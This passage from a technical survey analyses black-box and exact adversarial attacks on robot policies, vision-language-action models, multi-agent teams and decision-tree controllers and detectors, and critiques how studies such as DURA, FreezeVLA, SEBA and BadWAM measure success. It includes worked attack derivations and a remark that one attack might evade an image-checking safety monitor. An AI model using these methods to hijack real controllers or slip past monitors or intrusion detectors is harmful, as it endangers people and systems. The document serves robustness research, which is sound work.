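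The score helps only where the action responds to the observation. Under the earlier rule for discharging a battery, this happens only when the price is above 0.5. OpenVLA is a less clear case because it picks each part of its action from a fixed list of tokens and then converts the tokens to numbers. Its action therefore changes in small jumps and has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Changes to the observation that are large enough to cross a few jumps still reveal a trend. The same should hold for 20 charging levels, where the jumps are larger, but not for actions with no natural order, such as "brake" and "turn left".

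In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how much a graded score helps an attacker against an ImageNet classifier. With an L∞ budget of 0.05, their targeted attack took a median of 11,550 queries when the attacker saw class probabilities and 2.7 million when it saw only the top label. The label-only attack needed many queries to construct its own score by testing how well the target label survived random noise. Later hard-label attacks need fewer queries, so the ratio of more than 200 to 1 probably overstates the gap today.

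### Averaging random changes

To find out which way to change the observation, Ilyas and colleagues tried many random changes to all the features at once and weighted each change by the loss it produced. Changing one feature at a time is impractical for a camera image, which has too many features.

To see why this works, add Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to the observation and average the loss:

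$$L_\sigma(x)=\int L(z)\,q(z\mid x)\,dz,\qquad q(z\mid x)\propto e^{-\|z-x\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Only the density $q$ depends on $x$, and its gradient is $q\,(z-x)/\sigma^2$. Writing $z=x+\sigma u$, where $u$ is standard Gaussian noise, gives

$$\nabla L_\sigma(x)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\sigma u)\,u\big]\approx\frac{1}{\sigma K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(L(x+\sigma u_k)-b\big)\,u_k .$$

The derivation never differentiates $L$ or the policy. The constant $b$ does not affect the expected result, because the random changes average to zero, but a value near the average loss makes the estimate less noisy. Testing each change together with its opposite also reduces the noise. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) relates the estimate to a standard reinforcement learning method. In these terms, the attacker is an agent that makes one decision, choosing a perturbation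 to make the loss low.

For example, suppose a controller sets a battery's charging rate to $0.2+2x_1-x_2$, a formula the attacker does not know. At the observation (0, 0) the rate is 0.2, and the attacker wants 0.5. The attacker tries four changes to the observation with $\sigma=0.1$, using +1s and −1s instead of Gaussian noise.

| Change $u$ | Action | Squared distance to the target | Squared distance from the original action |
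|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.1 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The attacker weights each change by its distance to the target, averages the results, and divides by 0.1 to get (−1.2, 0.6), which is the exact gradient here. To lower the loss, the attacker moves in the opposite direction, raising $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$. Changing each by 0.1 reaches the target.

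An untargeted attacker would use the last column, where the weighted changes cancel and the estimate is zero. The exact gradient of this distance is also zero at the start, so the attacker has to take a random step first, which isn't necessary when the attacker names a target.

The average also has a slope when the policy itself has none. The earlier rule, for example, charges the battery when the price is below 0.30. If the reading is 0.31 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, the controller charges on about 31% of queries, and this share rises by nearly 2 percentage points for each 0.001 taken off the price. At a reading of 0.90, the threshold is 30 standard deviations away, so the noisy reading practically never crosses it. HopSkipJump uses nearly the same average, with +1 and −1 in place of the loss, and has to reach the edge of the target region before it can estimate a slope.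 With a continuous action, an attacker can usually start from the original observation.

### A patch made from the robot's actions

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) used this estimate against VLAs in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Their attack, DURA, puts a single patch in the robot's view and tries to make the robot take a target action whenever the patch is visible. The patch covers a limited part of the image, but there is no limit $\varepsilon$ on how much each pixel inside it may change. In the black-box version, the attacker submits images and instructions and sees only the VLA's planned actions.

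The loss is the squared distance above, weighted most heavily toward the arm's movement, less toward its rotation and least toward the gripper. DURA averages it over many camera frames and instructions so that one patch works throughout a task. It makes its random changes to the compressed representation inside an image generator rather than to the pixels, and the generator keeps the patch looking like an ordinary picture. Each patch took 100 updates of 2,048 queries, or 204,800 queries in total, and the attacker needs no further queries once the patch is in place.

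*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) adapts TMA, an earlier targeted attack that requires full access, for comparison. It describes TMA as forcing a VLA to predict specific trajectories. The adapted version, TMA-NES, estimates its gradient from the same number of queries but changes the pixels directly. The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates in per cent on the four groups of LIBERO tasks, with patches made using a model trained in simulation.

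| Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 23.5 |
| Harmless picture | 27.0 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 67.0 | 39.5 |
| TMA-NES | 43.0 | 36.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 42.3 |
| DURA, black-box | 100.0 | 96.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 86.0 |

The harmless picture is the more informative baseline. Just having it in view raised the failure rate by 16 points, about a quarter of DURA's total effect. TMA-NES did worse than the harmless picture on two of the four groups and only 3 points better on average, so there is little evidence that its search helped. DURA beat the harmless picture by 46.5 points on average, but by only 13 on the long tasks, where the robot often failed anyway.

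As the number of queries per update increased from 128 to 2,048, the failure rate under DURA rose from 49% to 100%, while the rate under TMA-NES stayed between about 40% and 48%. (The 100% matches DURA's result on the Spatial tasks, not its average.) What the attacker randomises therefore seems to matter at least as much as how many queries it makes. Against π0-FAST, a VLA that plans several actions at a time, DURA caused every episode to fail, compared with 31.3% of episodes for TMA-NES and 20.8% for a harmless picture.

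### Failed tasks are not forced actions

Han and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but they are rates of task failure, so they cannot be used to tell whether an attacker controlled the robot or only disrupted it. In their results for attackers with full access, UADA, an untargeted attack that pushes the robot's actions as far as possible from their normal values, caused failure in 100% of episodes. TMA, which aims at a particular action, caused failure in 99.8%.

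The action-match rate is the fraction of steps in an episode on which the robot took the target action, averaged over episodes. The researchers report it for OpenVLA in an appendix.

| Patch | Action-match rate | Range across task groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 19–32% |
| DURA, black-box | 67.3% | 48–84% |
| DURA, full access | 82.0% | 61–99% |

With full access, DURA made every task fail, yet on 18% of steps the robot did something other than what the attacker had chosen. The black-box patch missed on about a third of steps. On the other hand, a robot with no patch in view already matched the target on a quarter of its steps. If $m$ is the match rate under attack and $m_0$ the rate without one, then

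$$\frac{m-m_0}{1-m_0}$$

measures how much of the remaining room the attack used. It is 56% for the black-box patch and 76% with full access. These figures are good evidence of partial control, and much better evidence than the failure rate.

The baseline could still be too low. Han and colleagues' action-match test compares DURA only with no patch, so it cannot show whether the optimised patch itself caused the robot to freeze, as they conclude, or whether a harmless picture might also make it hesitate. Most episodes without a patch also end when the robot completes its task, whereas a failed episode can continue until time runs out. If a robot tends to stall once it has gone off course, it will match a target of standing still for the rest of the episode, whatever made it fail.

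Other studies use controls that would help settle such questions. *AgentHijack* (2026), which attacks AI agents that operate a computer from screenshots, reports three success rates: how often the model writes the attacker's text, how often the software parses that text as the target action, and how often the computer ends up in the intended state. It also tests harmless patches cut from ordinary web pages, random patches, and optimised patches in the wrong position.

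*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* counts only cases in which the robot completes its own task when unattacked and can do what the attacker wants when told to directly. This excludes failures that would have happened anyway and targets that the robot could never have reached. In DURA's main table, by contrast, 23.5% of episodes fail without a patch, and readers have to subtract this baseline themselves.

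A third control matches the size of the disturbance. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) examines whether a robot can recover after a patch disappears. It compares the attack with errors of the same average size added directly to the robot's actions, including errors that always point the same way. If an attack does no more harm than these errors, the particular actions it induces may not matter much.

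### When the target is to stay still

The action-match figures above are for freezing, a target that makes it especially easy to confuse controlling a robot with making it fail. A robot that never moves cannot finish its task, so a perfectly successful freezing attack produces a failure rate of 100%. But that rate alone would not prove that the attack froze the robot, because a robot can also fail by dropping an object, reaching for the wrong one or getting stuck, and only getting stuck resembles freezing.

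*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this confusion by measuring the model's output directly. The attacker has full access to the VLA but does not know which instruction the user will give, so it optimises the camera image against 20 different instructions. The attack counts as successful if the VLA consistently outputs the token for inaction. For OpenVLA this is a "do nothing" token, and for SpatialVLA and π0 it is the token that ends a sequence of actions. With an L∞ budget of 4/255, the attack froze OpenVLA on 95.4% of images, SpatialVLA on 73.3% and π0 on 59.8%. Random noise froze OpenVLA on 8.3% of images and never froze the other two.

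Han and colleagues list the 95.4% in their table of failure rates, next to results that count failed tasks. The two measures may be close for a frozen robot, but the 95.4% is based on the output for each image, and the other results are based on whole episodes.

Wang and colleagues point out that freezing a robot also keeps its camera view the same, whereas a wrong movement can shift the camera and spoil the perturbation. A high match rate for "stay still" is therefore weak evidence that the same method could make the robot move left for an entire episode. Freezing is also harder to notice, because an operator may think the robot is on standby or has finished.

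Han and colleagues test control more directly in one demonstration. They placed a printed patch in a real robot arm's view while it was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped, resumed when they removed the patch, and stopped again when they put it back. A general tendency to fail is an unlikely explanation, because the same episode includes periods with and without the patch. The paper shows this in a sequence of pictures and gives no success rate. A stricter test would use two patches with opposite targets, such as left and right, and check that each patch produced its target movement more often than the other patch did.

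### Training the attacker in advance

DURA's patch is the same in every frame. An attacker who wants to fit a new perturbation to each frame would normally have to search again at every step. Square Attack and SimBA, two query-based attacks from image classification, used 202 and 400 queries per step when Huang and colleagues applied them to simulated robots. Their own attack, SEBA, used 800,000 queries in training and none during the attack, so it uses fewer queries in total than SimBA after 2,000 attacked steps and fewer than Square Attack after about 4,000.

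The victims were neural policies with continuous actions, trained on camera images. The attacker could see images, actions and rewards, but no gradients, and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. SEBA trains three main parts:

- **A substitute critic** estimates the total future reward from an altered image and the action that the victim took on it.
- **A perturbation generator** turns each image into a perturbation in one pass. It learns to lower the critic's estimate, while a second network penalises images that look altered.
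- **A world model** predicts the next images and rewards, so that some of the training can take place in imagined episodes.

If $r$ is the reward, $x'$ the altered image and $x'_{\text{next}}$ the altered image at the next step, the critic learns to predict

$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x'_{\text{next}})}\big[\hat Q(x'_{\text{next}},a)\big].$$

The researchers train the generator and the critic alternately because training them together was unstable. The critic is differentiable, so the generator can learn from its gradient even though the victim provides none. However, this gradient passes only through the image. The victim's action enters the critic as a fixed number, so the gradient does not show how altering the image would change the action. The critic has to learn which altered images go with low rewards. This may be why it needs to train on altered images. When the researchers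 trained it on unaltered ones, a walking robot's return under attack rose from 36 to 118.

The world model reduced the number of steps the attack needed in the real environment from 800,000 to 160,000, and the attack was about as strong as without it. The number of victim queries stayed at 800,000, because the victim still has to choose an action for every imagined image. The world model would therefore help an attacker who has a copy of the policy but little access to the robot, but not one who has to limit queries to the policy.

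SEBA lowered the return on all five robot tasks to near zero. A running robot's return fell from 859 to 1.6, compared with 52 under SimBA, 183 under Square Attack and 151 under PGD with full access to the victim. When an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, it can be a sign of gradient masking, but these attacks also had different aims. SEBA trains on future reward, which an attack on one frame at a time may ignore. On three Atari games, where the actions are discrete, PA-AD used the victim's gradients and did more damage than SEBA. In Pong, for example, PA-AD lowered the score from 21 to −21, while SEBA lowered it to 3.

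#### Hitting an interval

For the targeted attacks, Huang and colleagues changed the generator's objective to favour actions inside the chosen interval. The table gives the percentage of attacked steps on which the chosen component of the action fell inside that interval. PGD and the critic-based attack had full access to the victim.

| Task | Interval | PGD | Critic-based | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
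| Cheetah, running | 0.3 to 0.5 | 60.8 | 68.1 | 96.6 |
| Walker, walking | −0.6 to −0.4 | 37.2 | 53.2 | 91.3 |
| Walker, running | −0.7 to −0.5 | 58.0 | 64.5 | 95.6 |
| Reacher, reaching for a target | 0.0 to 0.2 | 46.2 | 57.4 | 93.2 |
| Hopper, standing | 0.6 to 0.8 | 76.6 | 84.5 | 98.8 |

Unlike a failure rate, this measures the action itself, but the results don't include how often the component fell inside the interval without an attack. Each interval covers a tenth of the range from −1 to 1, so evenly spread values would land there 10% of the time, but real actions are not spread evenly. An arm that has reached its target may hold still with torques near zero, close to or inside the interval for that task. A standing hopper may repeat much the same torque at every step. The large differences between tasks under PGD could therefore reflect different base rates as well as different levels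 of difficulty.

SEBA's results would still indicate substantial control if the base rate were fairly high. By the formula used for DURA, the attack's share of the remaining steps would drop below half only if the walking robot's usual action fell inside the interval on more than about 83% of steps. The comparison with PGD is less secure. If the hopper's base rate were 70%, PGD's 76.6% would represent hardly any control. The results also do not show that SEBA could force a complete action, since each test covers only one component.

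### An untargeted attack with few queries

An attacker can also skip training and query the victim at each decision, if it needs few enough queries. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) attacks world-action models, which are robot policies that learn to predict future camera images along with actions. Its main attack is untargeted and looks for a perturbation that moves the planned actions as far as possible from those the model would plan on the true image.

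Each time the robot plans, the attacker makes 17 queries, one on the true image and then two in each of eight updates. In each update, the attacker draws a random pattern of +1s and −1s, tests it and its opposite, and moves every pixel value one step in the direction that changed the actions more. The L∞ budget was about 8/255. On LIBERO, the attack lowered one model's task success from 96.5% to 43.1%. On RoboTwin, a benchmark of two-armed tasks, success for the same type of model fell only from 92.1% to 84.4%.

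For two other models, Li and colleagues also tested random noise with the same budget and an attack with full access. The table gives the percentage of LIBERO tasks completed.

| Model | No attack | Random noise | BadWAM | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts images and actions together | 98.1 | 71.0 | 61.5 | 49.2 |
| Predicts images first, then actions | 98.4 | 75.2 | 66.1 | 52.8 |

The researchers describe random noise as much weaker, but it accounts for almost three-quarters of BadWAM's effect on both models. BadWAM adds little to random noise because it makes so few queries. The image has about 300,000 pixel values, and a single random pattern is almost at right angles to the best direction, so each update does little more than choose the better of two noise patterns. DURA, by contrast, averaged 2,048 patterns per update. A few queries can be enough for an untargeted attacker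 because many different disturbances make a robot fail, but a slightly better noise pattern would rarely be enough for a targeted attacker.

Even 17 queries may be too many for a moving robot. In a test of a variant that tries to leave the predicted images unchanged, raising the number of queries per plan from 1 to 32 increased the search time from 2.6 to 28.7 seconds for the first model, while task success fell only from 67.8% to 60.3%. The researchers' software also collected statistics during the search, so a faster version is possible. The variant was nearly as damaging as the main attack, but in a direct comparison it reduced the change in the predicted images only from 14.0 to 13.0 on the paper's scale. This is modest evidence that an attack could evade a safety monitor that checks those images.

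### Choosing a harmful action and then inducing it

A trained attacker can also decide which action to force. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked teams of agents in StarCraft battles, simulated football and navigation tasks. Their attack, AdapAM, works in two stages at every time step:

1. A selection policy, trained by reinforcement learning to lower the team's reward, picks one agent and the action that it should take.
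2. The attacker computes a perturbation on a network that imitates that agent, using Carlini and Wagner's method, and adds it to the agent's observation.

The attack divides the work as PA-AD does, but the attacker has no access to the agents' networks. Imitators replace these networks because a StarCraft agent chooses from a list of actions, so a query attack has no distance to the target to reduce. The threat model is still generous in letting the attacker control an agent's actions during training.

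AdapAM lowered the win rate from 100% to zero in the two smaller StarCraft battles and in both football tasks. In the two larger battles, it lowered the win rates from 100% to 22% and from 94% to 28%. Adding random perturbations to every agent lowered them slightly further, to 16% and 23%, but required perturbations about twice as large and affected the whole team. Choosing one agent and one action therefore made the attack less conspicuous, but did not clearly make it stronger.

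Chen and colleagues report rewards and win rates, but not how often the selected agent took the selected action. They cite the 100% success rate of Carlini and Wagner's method, but that rate applies to the network on which the attacker computes the perturbation. Here that network is the imitator, and the real agent may respond with a different action, as with other substitutes. The win rate doesn't show how often the attack induced the selected action, because the selection policy learns from what the team actually did. If the imitators could not induce a certain action, selecting it would have brought the policy little reward. The policy could then have learned to select other actions, including ones whose perturbations did harm by causing a different mistake.

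## Decision trees and rules: searching the regions exactly

An attacker who can read a decision tree can attack it without queries, a substitute model, or softened splits that provide a gradient. Each split compares one reading with a threshold, so the observations that reach a given leaf form a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each reading. An action's decision region consists of the boxes of all the leaves that output it. The attacker can calculate the distance to each of the wanted action's boxes and pick the nearest.

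### A controller with four boxes

A battery controller might read two values, the price of electricity and how full the battery is. If the price is below 0.4, it charges when the battery is below 0.8 and otherwise holds. If the price is 0.4 or more, it discharges when the battery is at least 0.3 and otherwise holds.

If a box runs from $l_j$ to $r_j$ along reading $j$, its L∞ distance from the observation $x$ is

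$$\max_j\,\max(l_j-x_j,\;x_j-r_j,\;0).$$

A reading already inside the box's limits can stay where it is. Every other reading has to move to the nearer limit, and the largest of these moves is the distance to the box. At a price of 0.35 and a battery level of 0.6, the controller charges.

| Box | Action | Change in price | Change in battery | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price below 0.4, battery below 0.8 | Charge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
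| Price below 0.4, battery 0.8 or more | Hold | 0 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| Price 0.4 or more, battery 0.3 or more | Discharge | +0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Price 0.4 or more, battery below 0.3 | Hold | +0.05 | −0.30 | 0.30 |

The distance is 0.05 to "discharge" and 0.20 to "hold", the smaller of the two entries for "hold". Discharging is the most harmful target because it reverses the controller's decision. It is also the nearest, so an untargeted attacker would find it too. The boxes for opposite actions touch in this tree, whereas small perturbations usually moved the 20-action controller described earlier only to a neighbouring level of charging.

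The order depends on the observation. At the same price but a battery level of 0.1, "hold" is 0.05 away and "discharge" is 0.20 away, because the attacker must now raise both readings. An untargeted attack on this observation would only make the controller idle.

The table covers every box, so it also proves which attacks are impossible. From the original observation, no perturbation of 0.04 changes the action, and a perturbation of 0.1 can force "discharge" but not "hold". A failed gradient or query attack would not prove either limit. If the attacker can alter only the battery reading, no perturbation of any size can force "discharge", and the untargeted distance rises from 0.05 to 0.20.

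Hand-written rules work the same way if every condition compares one reading with a fixed number. A rule such as "discharge if the load exceeds the solar output" has a slanted boundary, so its regions are not boxes. An attacker can still find the nearest point with linear programming.

### Why the boxes multiply

Random forests and boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees. If three trees with one threshold each vote on whether to charge, an observation reaches one leaf in each tree, so there are up to $2^3=8$ combinations of leaves. With 100 such trees there are up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Some combinations are impossible, such as one that requires a price both below 0.3 and above 0.5. Each remaining combination is again a box with a constant output, but there are too many boxes to list.

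The attacker also has to choose which trees' votes to change. If all three trees vote to charge, and their thresholds lie 0.05, 0.20 and 0.30 away on three different readings, the majority changes at 0.20, when the second vote does. When trees share readings, a change that wins one vote may lose another.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each with three conditions joined by "or". Each variable becomes a reading, which counts as true above 0.5. Each of the $m$ clauses becomes a small tree that outputs 1 if the clause holds and $-m$ if it fails. The total is $m$ if every clause holds and at most −1 otherwise, so finding an observation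 with a positive total solves 3-SAT.

The proof doesn't depend on distance, so even deciding whether an ensemble ever gives a particular answer is hard in the worst case. For a targeted attacker, finding out whether the target region exists can therefore be as hard as finding its nearest point. With a single tree, the attacker only has to check the leaves. Trained ensembles may be easier than the worst case.

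### Handing the search to a solver

Kantchelian and colleagues turn the search into a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Applied to the four-box controller, their method uses one variable for each threshold. Let $p=1$ if the price is below 0.4, $q=1$ if the battery is below 0.8, and $r=1$ if the battery is below 0.3, with each variable 0 otherwise. Let $l_1$ to $l_4$ stand for the leaves in the order of the table, with 1 for the leaf that the observation reaches. The constraints are

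$$r\le q,\qquad l_1+l_2+l_3+l_4=1,\qquad l_1+l_2=p,$$

$$l_1\le q\le 1-l_2,\qquad l_4\le r\le 1-l_3 .$$

The first holds because a battery below 0.3 is also below 0.8. The rest ensure that the observation reaches exactly one leaf and that this leaf agrees with the tests. The solver then makes the distance $b$ as small as possible, subject to

$$0.05(1-p)\le b,\qquad 0.20(1-q)+0.30\,r\le b ,$$

where the left-hand sides are the changes in price and battery level.

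One more constraint encodes the attacker's goal. Requiring $l_3=1$ makes the action "discharge" and gives $b=0.05$. Requiring $l_2+l_4=1$ makes it "hold" and gives $b=0.20$. Requiring only $l_1=0$ forces the action to change, to any other, and again gives $b=0.05$.

In an ensemble, each tree has its own leaf variables, and trees that share a threshold share its variable. A constraint on the sum of the leaf values replaces the constraint on a single leaf. The solver can discard large groups of boxes when none of them could beat the best solution so far. It also accepts constraints on which inputs are valid, such as requiring exactly one of several yes-or-no readings to be true.

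Kantchelian and colleagues used this search on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. Boosted trees and a random forest were among the most accurate models, but they could be fooled with the smallest perturbations under all four size measures tested. The comparison with a neural network may exaggerate the trees' weakness somewhat, because the network's perturbations came from a gradient search that may have missed smaller ones. But the trees were also easier to fool than linear classifiers, whose smallest perturbations were computed exactly.

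### Changing one leaf at a time

Exact search can be slow. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, give up the guarantee of finding the smallest perturbation in exchange for speed:

1. Start from an observation that the ensemble already misclassifies, and note the leaf it reaches in each tree.
2. List the boxes that differ from the current one in a single tree's leaf and lie closer to the original observation.
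3. Move to the closest of these that the ensemble still misclassifies.
4. Repeat until no such box is closer.

The search only needs to check the trees whose limits stop the current point from moving closer to the original input. On ten-class digit images, it took about 160 steps and examined about 370 boxes per step. Hard-label attacks such as HopSkipJump follow the decision boundary and can get stuck in one of its many corners, but this search can get past a corner by replacing a leaf.

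The table gives the average L∞ perturbation and the time per example for ordinary boosted trees, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1.

| Data | Exact search | Time | One leaf at a time | Time | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 | 0.01 s | 0.235 | 0.001 s | 0.256 |
| Forest cover | 0.028 | 10 min | 0.032 | 0.04 s | 0.074 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.014 | 375 s | 0.029 | 0.24 s | 0.117 |
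| Particle collisions | 0.004 | 52 min | 0.004 | 0.04 s | 0.012 |

The exact figures in the last three rows are averages over 50 examples instead of 500. On the digits, HopSkipJump's perturbations were about eight times the exact minimum, so a tester who relied on it would greatly overestimate the trees' robustness. The distances that OPT found on boosted trees are also upper bounds on the minimum. The one-leaf search found perturbations about twice the minimum on the digits, but on random forests its perturbations were within 17% of the minimum on every dataset.

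### Naming one class among several

A multiclass boosted ensemble usually has a separate group of trees for each class $a$, whose outputs sum to $F_a(z)$. An untargeted attack succeeds once any other class outscores the original, so a search can compare two classes at a time. In classifying the ten digits, Zhang and colleagues count only the trees for the original class and the starting example's class, which make up 400 of the ensemble's 2,000 trees.

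A targeted attack on class $t$ has to satisfy

$$F_t(z)>F_a(z)\quad\text{for every }a\neq t ,$$

which means nine constraints instead of one, over all 2,000 trees. As in the earlier three-action example, a perturbation that lifts the target above the original class may lift a third class higher still, so a two-class search gives only a lower bound on the targeted distance $d_t$. Running it against all nine rivals and taking the smallest result gives the exact untargeted distance $d_U$.

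Zhang and colleagues note that their method extends to targeted attacks, but they describe and test only the untargeted version. A targeted version would have to start from an observation that already produces the target, as the hard-label attacks do.

### Two cybersecurity studies that seem to disagree

Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about random forests and XGBoost models that detect cyberattacks. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found them highly vulnerable. They tested models that recognised phishing web addresses or malicious network traffic, and averaged accuracy over ten perturbation budgets from zero to 0.30 standard deviations.

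On the phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy was 98% without an attack. It averaged 98% under ZOO, 65% under HopSkipJump and 36% under Square Attack. ZOO estimates a gradient by slightly changing one feature at a time. Giving it ten times as many steps made no difference on these data, as one would expect when such small changes rarely move an input out of its current box. Square Attack is a random search that uses the model's scores. Under this attack, the random forest's accuracy averaged 79% on the phishing data but 18% on one set of network traffic.

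In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) tested whether an intruder could alter malicious network traffic so that a detector would classify it as harmless. Exact search proved that, within the main budget, the random forest would still detect at least 99.8% of the malicious connections tested, and XGBoost at least 100.0% after rounding. With a much larger budget, the guaranteed rates were 98.8% for the random forest and 99.3% for XGBoost.

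| | Rajhans and Khawarev | Zaro |
|---|---|---|
| Features the attacker may change | All | 42 of 82 |
| Budget (L∞) | Up to 0.30 standard deviations | 0.2 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale; 0.5 as a stress test |
| Rules for valid values | None | Values stay within the training range, counts stay whole, and each minimum, mean and maximum stay in order |
| What counts as a success | Any wrong label | Malicious traffic labelled harmless |
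| Strongest test of the trees | Random search with 150 queries | Exact search |

Both results can be correct. Every altered record that fooled a model in the first study is a real adversarial example under that study's rules, and Zaro's guarantees are proofs under stricter rules. A small budget probably doesn't explain the trees' robustness in Zaro's study, because the main budget let an intruder roughly double a typical feature and the larger one let them multiply it by five. High accuracy doesn't explain it either, because one of Rajhans and Khawarev's XGBoost models was 99.8% accurate without an attack but averaged 46% under Square Attack.

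The limits on what the intruder can change are a more likely cause. Zaro's intruder controls what its own machine sends but not how the victim's server replies, so features that describe the replies stay fixed. In the four-box controller, fixing the price reading made "discharge" unreachable, and something similar may happen here. Zaro suggests that many of the trees' splits use features the intruder cannot change, but does not check this. Repeating the exact search with all 82 features open to change would test it. The limits did not protect a small neural network, which detected only 19% of the altered connections under the larger budget.

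Rajhans and Khawarev's attacks can also produce records that no real network would. One dataset represents each protocol by a number, so an attack may choose a value between two protocols. Their accuracy figures also count harmless traffic labelled as malicious, which doesn't help an intruder get past the detector. Their results probably overstate the danger from an intruder with limited control. The first study's assumptions are more realistic for an attacker who can rewrite every reading before it reaches the model, much as the attackers of the battery controllers could rewrite most of theirs.

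### A hard-label attack on tables of data

In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) attacked decision trees, random forests and boosted trees using only the predicted class. Their attack ranks features by SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and alters the influential ones until the predicted class changes. It then finds the decision boundary by bisection and moves features back towards their original values. The targeted version accepts a change only if the model still predicts the target class.

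The reported targeted success rates were 95.7–100% for single trees and 95.8–100% for ensembles, but these figures are weak evidence that trees are easy to control. The main results don't include perturbation sizes, and with no limit on size, a targeted attack can succeed by moving the input to any observation of the target class. Three of the five datasets have only two classes, so their targeted and untargeted goals are the same. The most informative case is forest cover, a seven-class dataset on which the attack succeeded for 97.6% of examples against a single tree.

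The number of queries is also unclear. The paper reports at most ten iterations per example, but its analysis of query use leaves out the queries needed to estimate the SHAP values.

### Training trees to resist perturbations

An ordinary training algorithm picks the split that best separates the training examples, even if many of them lie close to the threshold. In 2019, Chen and colleagues proposed picking the split that performs best under the worst permitted perturbation. In their ten-point illustration, one split classifies eight points correctly, but an attacker can push any point across it and so leave none correct. Another split classifies seven correctly, and all seven stay correct under any permitted perturbation, so robust training picks this one.

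Boosted trees trained this way were much harder to attack in Zhang and colleagues' tests. On the digits, the average exact distance rose from 0.014 to 0.270.

In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) compared eight training methods on six datasets and checked the results with exact search. The table gives median percentage accuracy without and with an attack. The robust forest uses a fast version of Chen and colleagues' method. Groot is a later method that also chooses splits by their worst case.

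| Data | Ordinary forest | Robust forest | Groot forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 77 / 10 | 76 / 73 | 77 / 76 |
| Malware | 58 / 41 | 60 / 57 | 59 / 58 |
| Radar signals | 92 / 83 | 94 / 88 | 94 / 92 |
| Income | 85 / 84 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 84 |

Robust training helped most where the ordinary forest was weakest, and there was almost nothing to improve on the income data. Accuracy under attack can also be misleading because, as Gerlach and colleagues point out, a model can gain robustness by usually predicting the most common class. Similarly, a controller that always holds has no adversarial examples but saves no electricity.

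Training a model to resist one kind of perturbation may not protect it against another. Kantchelian and colleagues added altered digits, each with up to 28 pixels changed, to the training data at every round of boosting. The resulting model resisted attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, but became more vulnerable to small changes spread over many pixels. Rajhans and Khawarev retrained their models on examples from Square Attack. On the phishing data, XGBoost's average accuracy under that attack rose from 37% to 76%, while the random forest's fell from 77% to 72%.

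Robust ensembles can also be slow to check. After a day, the solver had not finished checking Kantchelian and colleagues' hardened model. Gerlach and colleagues found that checking time rose steeply with the depth and number of trees, and that using a tenth as many trees made checking between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster.

All of these methods train the model to resist any change of class. A controller's owner may care more about some changes than others, and could accept a narrow margin between "charge" and "hold" in return for a wider one between "charge" and "discharge".

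### Trees that act as policies

Almost all of this evidence concerns classifiers, but *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) studies decision trees used as control policies. Its method, VIPER, trains a neural policy by reinforcement learning, uses that policy to label observations with actions, and fits a decision tree to the labels. The paper describes how to verify the tree's robustness and reports that this scales to far larger problems than the methods available for neural policies. This is evidence that exact checking is practical for tree policies, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker could force a chosen action. A guarantee for the tree also doesn't cover the neural policy it imitates, because the two may respond differently to the same altered observation.

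For a single tree, exact search finds the set of actions an attacker can force within the budget at each state, which is one of the inputs to the earlier equation for the lowest return an attacker can force. For the four-box controller at a price of 0.35, a battery level of 0.6 and a budget of 0.1, the set is "charge" and "discharge". An attacker can compute this set from the tree for every state, along with the false readings that produce each action. To choose between the actions, the attacker still has to predict how the building will respond over the following hours.

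## Policies that search or plan before acting

An attacker can read a decision tree's regions from its thresholds. A program that searches before it acts also has decision regions, but they are not listed anywhere because the program computes each action by comparing possible futures. The attacker generally has to run the search to learn which action an altered observation produces.

### How tree search chooses a move

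Strong Go programs combine a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value, which estimates the current player's chance of winning. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play, at every point taking the move $a$ with the highest total

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)} .$$

$Q$ is the average value found so far after move $a$, $P$ is the network's probability for that move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that included it, $N(s)$ is the total for all moves from $s$, and $c$ is a constant. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages along the line. After a fixed number of simulations, the program plays the move it tried most often.

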